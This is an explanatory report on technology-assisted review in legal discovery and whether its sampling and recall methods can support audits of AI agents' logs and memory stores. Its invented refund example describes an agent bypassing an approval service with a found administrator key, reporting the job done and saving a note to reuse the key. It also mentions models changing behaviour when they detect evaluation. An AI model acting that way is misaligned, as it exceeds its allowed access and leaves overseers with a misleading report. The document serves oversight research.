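# Technology-assisted review in legal discovery as a precedent for auditing AI agents' memories and logs

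## What is technology-assisted review, and why compare it with auditing AI agents?

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is a way of searching large collections of documents for a lawsuit. Software, guided by human judgments or instructions, ranks the documents or labels them as relevant or not. Lawyers use it when a case involves more email and files than people could read. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision. They now also produce more text than anyone can read, mostly in ordinary language, in the form of logs of what they did and notes for their own later use. Whether auditors of agents can use the same methods depends on what the lawyers were looking for and how they decided they had found enough.

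### Discovery

Discovery is the stage of a civil case, before trial, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. In the United States, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party request documents and electronically stored information in another party's "possession, custody, or control". The party that asks is called the requesting party, and the party that searches its own files and hands over the results is called the producing party. Rule 26 limits requests to unprivileged material that bears on a claim or defence, and requires the effort to be proportional to the needs of the case. Privilege chiefly protects confidential exchanges between clients and their lawyers.

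A document is responsive if it falls within the request. Suppose a customer sues a maker of heaters and requests all documents about overheating in one model. An engineer's email about a scorched casing on that model would be responsive. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) distinguish responsiveness from relevance, which only means that a document has something to do with the subject, but note that people often use the two words interchangeably. Requests tend to be broad because lawyers usually want "any and all" evidence on a topic, as Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) explain in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, and a single passage bearing on a disputed issue makes the whole document responsive.

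So the party that must search for a damaging email is the one that least wants to find it, while the requesting party, as Oard and colleagues put it, is flying "blind". As a safeguard, a lawyer must sign each response, certifying after "a reasonable inquiry" that it follows the rules and serves no improper purpose. A court must impose a sanction if the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification. The requesting party can also challenge a search when the documents it receives suggest that something is missing, though the law has never required a perfect search.

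All this was tedious but possible with paper, because filing cabinets were organised and somebody could usually say which drawers mattered. Email folders are seldom organised that way, and Grossman and Cormack consider it typically infeasible to review every email of even one person, let alone those of an organisation's key staff. Oard and colleagues describe the racketeering case that the US Justice Department brought against tobacco companies in 1999, in which 32 million White House emails became subject to discovery. The government ran hand-built keyword queries over 18 million of them and got about 200,000 hits, which 25 people spent six months reading one by one. The same team would have needed 45 years to read all 18 million at that pace, and nobody planned to read the 17.8 million that didn't match the queries.

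Keyword queries of this sort are a form of culling, which means removing material by a simple rule before the main review. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) reserve the term TAR for software that uses human decisions about a small part of a collection to label every document in it, or to rank them all from most to least likely to be responsive. Grossman and Cormack developed one of the leading TAR methods and say that they advocate it. *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (2013) lists "predictive coding" and "computer-assisted review" among the other names for TAR. A federal court first approved the practice in 2012. By 2026, a court was treating generative AI review, where a language model labels each document from written instructions, as a form of TAR, according to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative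 AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026).

### Measuring a search

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 documents, 300 are relevant. A search selects 1,000 for people to read and sets the rest aside.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for reading | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |
| Excluded set | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Whole collection | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

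Prevalence, which lawyers call "richness," is the share of the collection that is relevant (here 300 out of 10,000, or 3%). Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found (210 out of 300, or 70%). Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant (210 out of 1,000, or 21%). The excluded set is the 9,000 documents that nobody is due to read. Elusion is the share of that set that is relevant (90 out of 9,000, or 1%).

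Recall and elusion both describe the same 90 missed documents. The search missed three in ten relevant documents, but an elusion of 1% makes it look nearly perfect. When prevalence is low, meaning that few documents in the collection are relevant, even a useless search leaves an excluded set that is almost entirely irrelevant. In this collection, selecting 1,000 documents at random would give an elusion of only about 3%.

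In a real case, nobody has the full table. People read the selected documents, so they can fill in the top row, but they can't fill in the middle row without checking the excluded documents. The usual remedy is an elusion test, which ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes as a random sample of all the documents not slated for production or human review. In the example, a reviewer might draw 900 of the 9,000 excluded documents and find about 9 relevant ones. That suggests about 90 were missed in total, which, with the 210 found, gives an estimated recall of 70%. By chance, the sample could easily contain 6 or 13 relevant documents instead of 9. Definitions of the pool also differ slightly. The law firm Sidley reports that in a patent case over a neck-worn fan, the sample also had to cover documents that reviewers had read and rejected.

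Estimating how much a search missed requires checking the documents it excluded. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the selected documents alone, however many there are, cannot support a useful limit on what was missed. In the table's example, if the excluded set held 900 relevant documents instead of 90, recall would be 19%, but the 1,000 selected documents would be the same.

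Recall also depends on where the counting starts. If lawyers cull documents by keyword, then run TAR, then have people read what is left, each step loses some relevant documents, and the losses compound. Grossman and Cormack work through a case in which every step has 85% recall. The whole review finds 61% of the relevant documents, and it would find 72% without the keyword step. An accurate recall figure for the software alone can therefore be a poor guide to the recall of the whole review.

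### Agent logs and memory stores

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and deciding its next step in a loop. The log, or transcript, is the record of one run. It can hold the instructions, the model's written reasoning, each tool call and its result, and details such as timestamps and error codes.

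In an invented example, a shop asks an agent to process 40 refunds. The log opens with that instruction. Later, the agent notes in its reasoning that the approval service keeps timing out and that a configuration file contains an administrator's key. It uses the key in its next tool call, the output shows 40 completed refunds, and the agent reports in its closing message that the job is done. Anyone reading the whole log would notice that the agent had skipped the approval step, but someone who read only the first and last lines, or searched for the word "unauthorised", which never appears, would miss it.

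A memory store holds notes that an agent saves outside the model and reads again in later work. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the AI company's documentation for developers, the store is a directory of files that the model Claude can create, read, edit and delete, and which it checks before starting a task. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar feature in its coding product, where Claude writes notes for itself based on a user's corrections and preferences. After the refund job, the invented agent might save this:

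> Refunds: approval service is slow on Mondays. The key in the deploy folder works without it. Use that when the queue is long.

An agent's memory note is short and easy to read, but it matters more than the log because a later session may act on it. Several agents can share one memory store, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains, so one agent's bad habit could spread to the others. That product records which agent and session wrote each note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, finds that work on auditing memory is sparse and mostly shallow, and that an audit can inspect only a note's current contents if nobody recorded its origin and history. The agent may have rewritten the note since acting on it.

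Some agent memory is not open to reading. *ForgetMeNot* (2026), a study of privacy in commercial agents, separates memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden from them. A model can also carry information in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and this memory is hard to audit. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with the question of where in the weights a user's birthday would be. It gives this difficulty as one reason most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

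### The argument under test

The case for auditing AI agents through their notes and logs starts with the fact that today's systems store their memories as text, which a person can read and check. Methods for examining a model's internals are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report that draws on interviews with 25 experts.

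A person can check a hundred notes, but not the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in a single investigation in 2026. At that scale, scanners (programs or language models that check logs for a stated pattern) do nearly all the reading, and people see only what the scanners flag. If a scanner finds a stolen key, a person can confirm it in the log. If it finds nothing, the agents could have behaved well, or the scanner could have missed their misbehavior. Dubois and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched logs for agents refusing a task, using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. UK AISI used a monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its tests, and it treats the totals as lower bounds because the monitor could have missed some attempts.

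Plain-language records therefore make oversight possible at scale only if reviewers can use the records they read to draw conclusions about the ones they don't. Lawyers have had to do this for years, with documents that are also readable one at a time but too numerous to read in full. This report tests the argument that auditors of AI agents can use lawyers' methods, and the standards courts have come to accept for them, to judge how far to trust a partial reading. No published work appears to make this comparison in full. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari come closest. Their mathematics covers any search that sets items aside unread, and they name legal discovery and compliance audits as examples, but they do not discuss agent logs.

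On a hopeful reading, courts have already solved a similar problem. They faced collections too large for any team to read, and a producing party with every reason to search carelessly. They required a reasonable process and someone accountable for it, not perfection. By 2020, as Grossman and Cormack record, courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia had approved TAR on those terms. The arithmetic of sampling is the same for emails and agents' notes. Agent records might be easier to review, since software can write them in a regular format, timestamp them and keep them in one place. An auditor could then use the lawyers' tests largely unchanged, and report an estimated recall instead of only a count of what a scanner found, as happens now.

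A sceptic could argue that courts solved an easier problem. A litigant needs enough of the relevant documents to argue a case, and if a search misses one email about the scorched casing, another may well contain the same information. An auditor may be looking for a single log among hundreds of millions, with no second copy. The engineer who wrote that email was not trying to evade a classifier, whereas Taylor and colleagues report that some models already recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour in response. Discovery also involves an opponent who knows some of the facts and can go to a judge, while a company that scans its own agents' logs may have no opponent to challenge it. The legal practice is also less settled than it can look from outside. In 2020 no organisation set standards for TAR or certified the tools, and *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha,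 Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes a profession increasingly anxious about how little it can see of the technology it relies on. Auditors may not always have text to review either, since Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might keep their memories in formats that people cannot read at all.

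## How does the software decide which documents matter?

A person gives TAR software search words, labelled examples or a written description, and the software uses them to sort documents that nobody has read. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from lawyers reading paper in warehouses in the 1990s, through keyword search in the early 2000s and machine learning in the 2010s, to language models now. Lawyers still use the older methods and often combine them.

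### Keyword search

A lawyer picks words that relevant documents are likely to contain and joins them with operators such as AND and OR. The software returns every document that matches, and people read those documents. The software doesn't rank them or learn from the readers' decisions.

Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), used documents from the energy company Enron. For a request about commodity deals known as prepay transactions, the query was "pre-pay" OR "swap". It matched 44% of the relevant documents, and fewer than 4% of its hits were relevant. Longer queries could also miss most of what was relevant. In two real legal matters, a 98-term query matched 99% of the relevant documents and a 46-term query matched 26%.

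### Training once

With machine learning, people supply examples instead of words by labeling some documents as relevant or not, and the software works out which features separate the two groups. The features can be very crude. Cormack and Grossman had their software cut each text into overlapping four-character pieces, note which of about a million possible pieces were present, and learn a weight for each one. A document's score is essentially the sum of the weights of its pieces. The software learns only that certain strings of characters turn up in documents that people marked relevant, not what a prepay transaction is.

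The older workflow trains the software first and applies it afterwards. Lawyers call it TAR 1. Emory, Pickens and Louis (2024), in *TAR 1 Reference Model*, divide it into five steps:

1. Scope: lawyers fix the collection and define what counts as responsive.
2. Control set: people label a random sample, which they keep out of training and use as a test.
3. Iterate: people label training documents, the software trains on them, and the team checks its predictions against the control set. They repeat this until more training no longer seems worthwhile.
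4. Classify: the software scores the whole collection and labels everything above a cutoff as responsive.
5. Validate: the team may test the result on further documents.

Lowering the cutoff retrieves more relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. The control set helps the team choose a cutoff, but only if nobody uses its documents to improve the model.

In passive learning, people choose the training examples in step 3, often at random. In simple active learning, the software picks the documents it is least certain about, and people label them. Some lawyers insisted on random selection because they thought hand-picked examples would bias the software. Cormack and Grossman reply with a hypothetical collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, where 1% of each kind is relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but only one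 relevant spreadsheet on average. More than a third of such sets would contain no relevant spreadsheets, so the software could easily learn that spreadsheets never matter. The same problem can arise with agent logs. If most runs are coding jobs and the misconduct happened in a few payment jobs, a random training set will consist mostly of coding jobs and may include no examples of the misconduct.

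### Continuous active learning

Continuous active learning (CAL) merges training with review. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), accordingly call it a single-stage protocol and one-time training a two-stage one. The loop runs like this:

1. Seed: find or write at least one relevant example.
2. Train: fit the software to all the labels so far.
3. Rank: score every unread document.
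4. Judge: have people read and label the documents at the top.
5. Retrain: add those labels and go back to step 2.
6. Stop: end the review when the top of the ranking yields too few relevant documents to justify more reading.

Suppose the heater company from the earlier example has 20 documents, five of them relevant. The seed is the words "H4" (the model) and "overheating", and people read two documents per round. A word gains one point for each relevant text that contains it and loses one for each irrelevant text that contains it. A document's score is the total for its words. Real software uses more sophisticated scoring but follows the same loop.

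| Main words in the document | Relevant? | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H4, overheating, casing | Yes | 2 (read) | | |
| H4, brochure, launch | No | 1 (read) | | |
| casing, scorched, return | Yes | 0 | 1 (read) | |
| casing, colour, paint | No | 0 | 1 (read) | |
| scorched, thermostat, supplier | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 (read) |
| return, refund, smoke | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 (read) |
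| beige, units, cooking | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 others on parking, menus and holidays | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, only two documents share a word with the seed. One is relevant and mentions the casing, so "casing" gains a point, which brings up two more documents in round 2. One of those is relevant and adds "scorched" and "return", which lead to two more relevant documents in round 3. Neither of the round 3 documents shares a word with the seed, and a search for "H4" OR "overheating" would have missed both.

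After six readings, the team has found four of the five relevant documents. In round 4, the software has no basis for ranking the rest, because the fifth, a complaint that the beige units are cooking, scores zero, as do the parking notices. CAL finds documents by their resemblance to relevant ones already found, so it is most likely to miss an isolated document with distinctive wording.

### The 2014 comparison

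Cormack and Grossman compared passive, simple active and continuous learning on eight review tasks. Four used the Enron documents and came from TREC, a series of public tests of search technology. The other four came from real legal matters. A simulated reviewer supplied the labels by repeating decisions from earlier reviews. Cormack and Grossman measured how many documents people would have to read, for training and review together, to reach 75% recall.

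| Task | Prevalence | Continuous | Simple active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Accounting rule FAS 140 | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Fantasy football | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Legal matter A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Legal matter B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
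| Legal matter C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Legal matter D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Reviewers had to read more documents with passive learning than with continuous active learning (CAL) in every task, and the difference was largest in the three tasks where relevant documents were rarest. This matters for agent logs, where misconduct is probably even rarer.

The table overstates the performance of simple active learning, which appears nearly as good as CAL. The figures for both one-time methods assume the best possible amount of training, which the researchers picked with hindsight. In the prepay task, simple active learning needed 7,000 documents if training stopped after 5,000, but 237,000 if it stopped after 2,000. A real team would have to guess when to stop training. With CAL, training continues throughout the review, so the team only has to decide when to end the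 review.

The test's designers advocate CAL, and the way documents were labeled is another reason for some caution. In the four legal matters, a document counted as relevant only if the original lawyers had produced it, so anything they overlooked counted as irrelevant. In the Enron tasks, the simulated reviewer's labels came from an earlier search in which Cormack had used a forerunner of CAL. That could have biased the labels towards documents CAL finds easily, although TREC's own assessors made the judgments used to measure recall. Neither labeling problem seems likely to explain a sixteenfold gap.

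### Starting from a single example

CAL can fail when the starting set contains too few relevant documents. When Cormack and Grossman replaced the keyword seed in the forecasts task with 1,000 random documents, only two of those were relevant. Reaching 75% recall then required reviewing 637,000 of the collection's roughly 724,000 documents, compared with 6,000 using the keyword seed.

Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, therefore reduce the seed to one relevant document, or a short description of the topic treated as one. The software also needs irrelevant examples, so in each round it takes a new random sample of 100 documents, presumes them irrelevant, trains, and then discards those labels. Nearly all the presumed labels are correct when few documents in the collection are relevant. Some are wrong when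 relevant documents are common, but the software still finds plenty of relevant documents because there are so many.

The first batch is a single document, and each later batch is about a tenth larger than the one before, with the increase rounded up to a whole document. Small early batches let the software correct itself quickly. If every batch had only one document, the software would have to rescore the collection after every judgment, which would take far too long with hundreds of thousands of documents.

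This version, seeded only with the text of the request, reached 75% recall on the four Enron tasks after 2,200 to 8,300 documents. The 2014 method, rerun with the same word-based features, needed 3,400 to 9,400. Seeding with a random relevant document or the top relevant hit from an ordinary search worked about as well as seeding with the request's text.

Across 211 topics, most of them subjects of news stories, the new version usually matched or beat the alternatives. The exceptions were generally topics where it struggled to find much beyond the seed. Cormack and Grossman argue that such a failure would be obvious, and that the user would start again with another seed. That is reasonable for a lawyer with good reason to think the documents exist. But an auditor who starts from one example of misconduct and finds no more can't tell whether the search failed or there was nothing more to find.

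### S-CAL: learning from a sample

CAL has people read nearly every relevant document, so the amount of reading grows with the number of relevant documents. In *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, Cormack and Grossman (2016) consider this effort justified when relevant items are rare and the stakes are high, as with legal evidence or security threats. It becomes impractical if a collection holds half a million relevant documents. Scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL) reduces the reading by running the loop on a random sample and having people read only part of each large batch.

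The patent *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach* sets out the arithmetic. Suppose the sample has 10,000 documents and people label at most 30 per batch. A later batch contains 200 documents, so they label 30 chosen at random and find 12 relevant. The software then adds 12 × 200/30 = 80 to its running estimate of the relevant documents found. In general:

new estimate = old estimate + r × B/b

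Here B is the size of the batch, b is the number of documents people labelled in it, and r is the number of those that were relevant. Together, the running estimates form an estimated recall curve for the whole search.

If the estimate ends at 400, the software multiplies it by 1.05 to correct for a tendency to undercount, which gives 420, or a prevalence of 4.2%. A team that wants 80% recall needs to find 336 of those 420. The software goes back to the first round in which the running estimate reached 336, takes a cutoff score from that round, and applies it to the full collection.

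Because batches grow by a tenth each round, doubling the sample adds only about seven rounds, or roughly 200 more labels in this example. A bigger collection need not require more labelling at all. But the method works only if the sample contains some of what the team is looking for. If ten of 481 million transcripts showed an agent stealing a key, a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include none of them.

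### Generative AI review

A language model predicts the next words of a text. Emory and colleagues explain how a prompt turns it into a classifier. The prompt contains a description of what the lawyer wants, the text of one document, and a yes-or-no question about whether the document is relevant. In their example, the topic is cows and the document mentions a farmer putting out bales for "the bovines". A keyword search for "cow" would miss this document, but a model trained on enormous amounts of text can make the connection. The model can also give a stray answer, such as "giraffe", and the review team has to decide whether to count that as a no or send the document to a person.

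Lawyers already write instructions for human reviewers, running from a few pages to dozens. *Beyond the Bar* presents the first study of using such instructions as the prompt in a live legal matter, with OpenAI's GPT-4 models doing the review. The workflow that Emory and colleagues recommend keeps the five steps of TAR 1, including the control set, but in step 3 the team improves the model by rewriting the prompt instead of labelling more examples. Emory and colleagues compare this to an older kind of TAR in which experts wrote if-then rules by hand.

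Relativity, which sells a generative AI review tool, warns that rewriting a prompt to fix one unusual case may cause an error in another, and that a prompt perfected on a small sample may do worse on the rest of the documents.

The language model judges each document separately and needs no examples of relevant documents to start, which helps when such documents are rare. A language-model scanner for agent logs can use the same procedure with a different prompt. But the model has to read every document, and correcting one label doesn't change how it judges the next document unless someone changes the prompt.

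Relativity's tool also gives the team less choice about where to set the cutoff. CAL ranks documents on a fine scale, so a team can stop almost anywhere. Relativity's tool grades each document from 0 to 4. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) found only two workable cutoffs in data from one review that used the tool. The strict cutoff included documents graded responsive or highly responsive, and the liberal one added marginal documents and those for which the tool had returned an error.

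Some newer systems also let the language model direct the search. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes any search as a series of choices between reading further down an existing ranking and creating a new one. CAL creates a new ranking by retraining, and a language model can do it by writing a new query. In the paper's tests, writing several queries at the start and switching to whichever list was producing relevant results found more of them than reading down one list. The tests used a standard search benchmark, not legal files, but a new query is one way to reach a document that resembles nothing found so far.

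### Filtered and unfiltered review

Once the software has selected a document, either a person reads it and decides, or the software's label stands. Cormack and Grossman call the first arrangement filtered review and the second unfiltered, and show that mixing them can reverse a comparison. The law firm Redgrave had tested two Relativity tools on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. It reported 88% recall for the generative AI tool and 64% for an older active-learning tool. But contract lawyers had the final say on what the older tool selected, while the generative tool's labels were final. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall for both tools under both arrangements:

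| | Older active-learning tool | Generative AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by contract lawyers | 64% | 60% |
| Unfiltered | 97% | 88% |

The tools were judged against one expert's reading of 1,000 random documents. The contract lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no tool could score much above 65% after their final review. The older tool's 97% is less impressive because it sent the reviewers 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection. Since the expert found only 73 responsive documents, the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

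A human filter can also damage the search. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on the Redgrave test, points out that a reviewer who wrongly rejects a document both removes it from the production and trains the software to avoid others like it. But Emory and colleagues note that without the filter, the producing party will hand over some irrelevant documents, which may be confidential, and perhaps privileged ones that its other checks missed.

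Auditors of AI agents face the same choice. If one auditor reports every log a scanner flags and another reports only the flags that staff confirmed, their totals measure different things, even if both use the same scanner.

### Culling first

Lawyers usually cull documents by person, date or keyword before any of these methods begins, so the software never assesses the documents they remove. Grossman and Cormack stress the difference between using keywords to exclude documents and using them to find the first training examples.

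The prepay query shows how much it matters whether lawyers use a query to seed training or to cull documents. With "pre-pay" OR "swap" as the seed, CAL reached 75% recall after 6,000 documents. Culling with the same query would have removed 56% of the relevant documents before training began, capping recall at 44%. In legal matter C, culling with the 46-term query would have capped recall at 26%, though the query worked well as a seed.

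Courts have had to decide whether a party may cull documents before using TAR. Grossman and Cormack complain that quality checks too often cover only the documents that survived the cull. Auditors could easily repeat this error with agent logs. For example, sending only failed runs to the scanner would save a lot of computing, but it would exclude the refund agent's log because that run ended with a report of success.

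## How accurate were human reviewers, keywords and software?

Lawyers have relied on keyword searches, human readers and trained software at different times, and researchers have measured what each missed. The tests from 1985 to 2011 used technology that is now outdated, but they still matter because they showed how badly searchers can misjudge their own success and how often competent readers disagree about the same document.

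### Keyword search

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword searching on the defence's documents in a large corporate lawsuit. The defence had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in STAIRS, an IBM program that could find any word or combination of words in the text. The two lead defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information and said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into queries. For each request, the lawyer read the results and asked for more searches until he or she could state in writing that the results were good enough.

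Blair and Maron looked for what the lawyers had missed by drawing random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Recall averaged 20% across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, and ranged from 3% to 79%. These figures are upper limits because they leave out any relevant documents in the parts of the collection that nobody sampled.

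Precision averaged 79%. The lawyers saw only the retrieved documents, most of which were relevant. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall, but the evidence was weak. Searches that the lawyers accepted at the first attempt had 85% precision, and the difference from the average could have been due to chance.

The searches failed mostly because people use many different words for the same thing. One request concerned an accident, and the queries combined that word with several names. Relevant documents called it an event, an incident, a situation, a problem or a difficulty, often without any of those names. Critics of what had happened tended to write "accident", while people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". For another request, Blair and Maron found four other names for a device called "trap correction",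 including "wire warp" and "air truck". After more than 40 hours they ran out of time, with more names still to find.

Adding words to a query to shorten the list of results made the search miss more relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 50% chance of thinking of a particular word, and half of the relevant documents contain it. A query with that one word finds a quarter of the relevant documents on average. If five such words occur independently and the searcher joins them with AND, the expected recall is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. Queries with four or five terms were common in the test.

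The computer scientist Gerard Salton disagreed with Blair and Maron's pessimism. Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* that Salton (1986) thought the searchers could have found more by broadening their queries or using the system's ranking, though they would have had to read more irrelevant documents. That is true in principle, but some single words retrieved more than 10,000 of the 40,000 documents, and the lawyers had no reason to read that many while they believed they had already found most of what they needed.

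### People reading the same documents

The obvious alternative to keyword searches is to have people read everything. Grossman and Cormack describe a 2010 study in which Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot checked how consistently people do this. The documents came from a US Justice Department inquiry into the merger of the telecoms companies Verizon and MCI, and lawyers had already reviewed them once. Two professional teams, A and B, then independently reviewed a random sample of 5,000.

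Researchers usually measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marked relevant. If one reviewer marks four documents, another marks three, and two are the same, the overlap is two out of five, or 40%. The overlap between Teams A and B was 28%. Each team's overlap with the original production was 16%. The two teams agreed on about 70% of the sample, but mostly on documents that neither marked relevant.

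Oot, who was a senior Verizon litigator as well as one of the researchers, ruled on the 1,487 documents where the teams disagreed. The teams' accuracy looks very different depending on whether his rulings or the original production serve as the correct answers:

| | Recall, Oot's rulings | Precision, Oot's rulings | Recall, original production | Precision, original production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
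| Team A (people) | 77% | 61% | 49% | 20% |
| Team B (people) | 84% | 56% | 53% | 18% |
| Team C (software) | | | 46% | 27% |
| Team D (software) | | | 53% | 30% |

The software teams have no score against Oot's rulings because one of them had used those rulings to build its system. Against the original production, software had about the same recall as people and slightly better precision. Grossman and Cormack consider this inconclusive, since the scores depended much more on the choice of answer key than on whether people or software did the review. The scores in the first two columns are inflated because a relevant document that both teams missed counted as irrelevant.

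### Software against people in 2009

Grossman and Cormack used results from TREC, the public tests of search technology, to make a more direct comparison. In 2009, TREC gave eleven teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, along with mock legal requests. For each request, a senior lawyer explained what counted as relevant. The University of Waterloo team used a forerunner of continuous active learning (CAL) on four requests. H5, a search company, used many very precise queries on a fifth request.

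The human figures come from reviewers whom TREC recruited to assess the teams' work. They read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and Grossman and Cormack used the results to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Law students reviewed the prepay and FAS 140 samples, and lawyers from professional review companies reviewed the other three.

| Request | Documents the software team read | Recall: software | Recall: people | Precision: software | Precision: people |
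|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 6,145 | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Accounting rule FAS 140 | 12,646 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 4,369 | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destroying documents | 20,000 | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Fantasy football | 34,446 | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 15,521 | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

On average, the software teams read 1.9% of the collection. Their precision was higher than the human reviewers' by far more than chance would explain. Their average recall was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the human reviewers had slightly or moderately higher recall on two of the five requests.

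The students were less careless than their 5% precision on prepay transactions makes them look. Judging from Waterloo's results, about 2,500 documents in the collection were relevant. At 76% recall and 5% precision, the students would have marked about 38,000 documents as relevant, of which some 36,000 were irrelevant. That is only about 4% of the more than 830,000 irrelevant documents in the collection. When relevant documents are this rare, even a small error rate on the irrelevant ones is enough for wrongly marked documents to far outnumber correctly marked ones.

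The professional reviewers also missed documents that should have been easy to identify. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that those reviewers had rejected and a software team had found. They judged 65% of the rejections plain mistakes, 31% misreadings of the guidelines and only 4% debatable. The missed documents included an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. and another asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues.

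This comparison calls for caution, partly because Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entries. He and Grossman also chose the two teams they thought most likely to beat human review, already knowing that those teams had the best results on their requests. They corrected their statistics for having chosen from eleven teams, and the significant differences remained significant. Their result shows that very good software teams could outperform these reviewers, but it is weak evidence about an average team.

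The answer key is a bigger worry. It started as the human reviewers' own judgments. Teams could appeal against any they thought wrong, and the senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. A team had no reason to appeal against a mistake in its favour, and it could consult the same senior lawyer while it worked. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), Cormack, Grossman and colleagues themselves hold that recall estimates mean something only if the validating judgments are independent of the process being tested.

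Some features of the test favoured the human reviewers. They had written guidelines that listed the relevant transactions and companies, while the software teams had to work these out themselves. Their samples also contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, where reading hundreds of thousands of irrelevant emails would probably have made them less attentive. The answer key still contained some of the reviewers' own mistakes, which Grossman and Cormack counted as correct when they scored the reviewers.

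### Relevance as one person's opinion

All these scores treat somebody's judgment as the truth, because there is no independent measure of relevance. Researchers choose a person, usually the most senior one available, and count everyone else's disagreements with that person as errors.

Expertise reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. Grossman and Cormack cite work by Ellen Voorhees, who had three sets of professional assessors judge documents on 49 topics. The judgments of any two sets overlapped by 42% to 49%, among the highest levels reported for different people. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for any search system, because people agree only about that well.

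Reviewers also contradict their own earlier decisions. Cormack and Grossman's 2017 paper, *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, reports on Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist, who had classified 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration as part of his job. More than two years later, he classified 2,798 of them again without seeing his first decisions. His two sets of judgments overlapped by 81% on which emails fell under a legal hold over the Virginia Tech shooting, 60% on which were archival records and 64% on which to restrict. Christman then resolved the contradictions himself and called it "a challenging review".

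By contrast, Blair and Maron had found that their two lawyers made almost perfectly consistent decisions when given some documents several times in a blind test. Blair and Maron did not give a figure or say how long they waited between tests. The lawyers were also judging answers to their own questions, which may be easier than applying an archive's rules.

The effect of disagreement on measured recall follows from simple algebra. Suppose two reviewers each mark n documents as relevant and s of those are the same. Their overlap is J = s/(2n − s). If one reviewer's decisions serve as the answer key, the other's recall is s/n, which works out as:

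recall = 2J/(1 + J)

Precision is the same, since both reviewers marked n documents. Software that learned one reviewer's judgments perfectly would get this score if the other reviewer graded it.

| Who judged | Overlap | Recall of one set of judgments against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's original reviewers and Team A | 16% | 28% |
| Teams A and B | 28% | 44% |
| Pairs of Voorhees's assessors | 42–49% | 59–66% |
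| One archivist twice, archival records | 60% | 75% |
| One archivist twice, restricted records | 64% | 78% |
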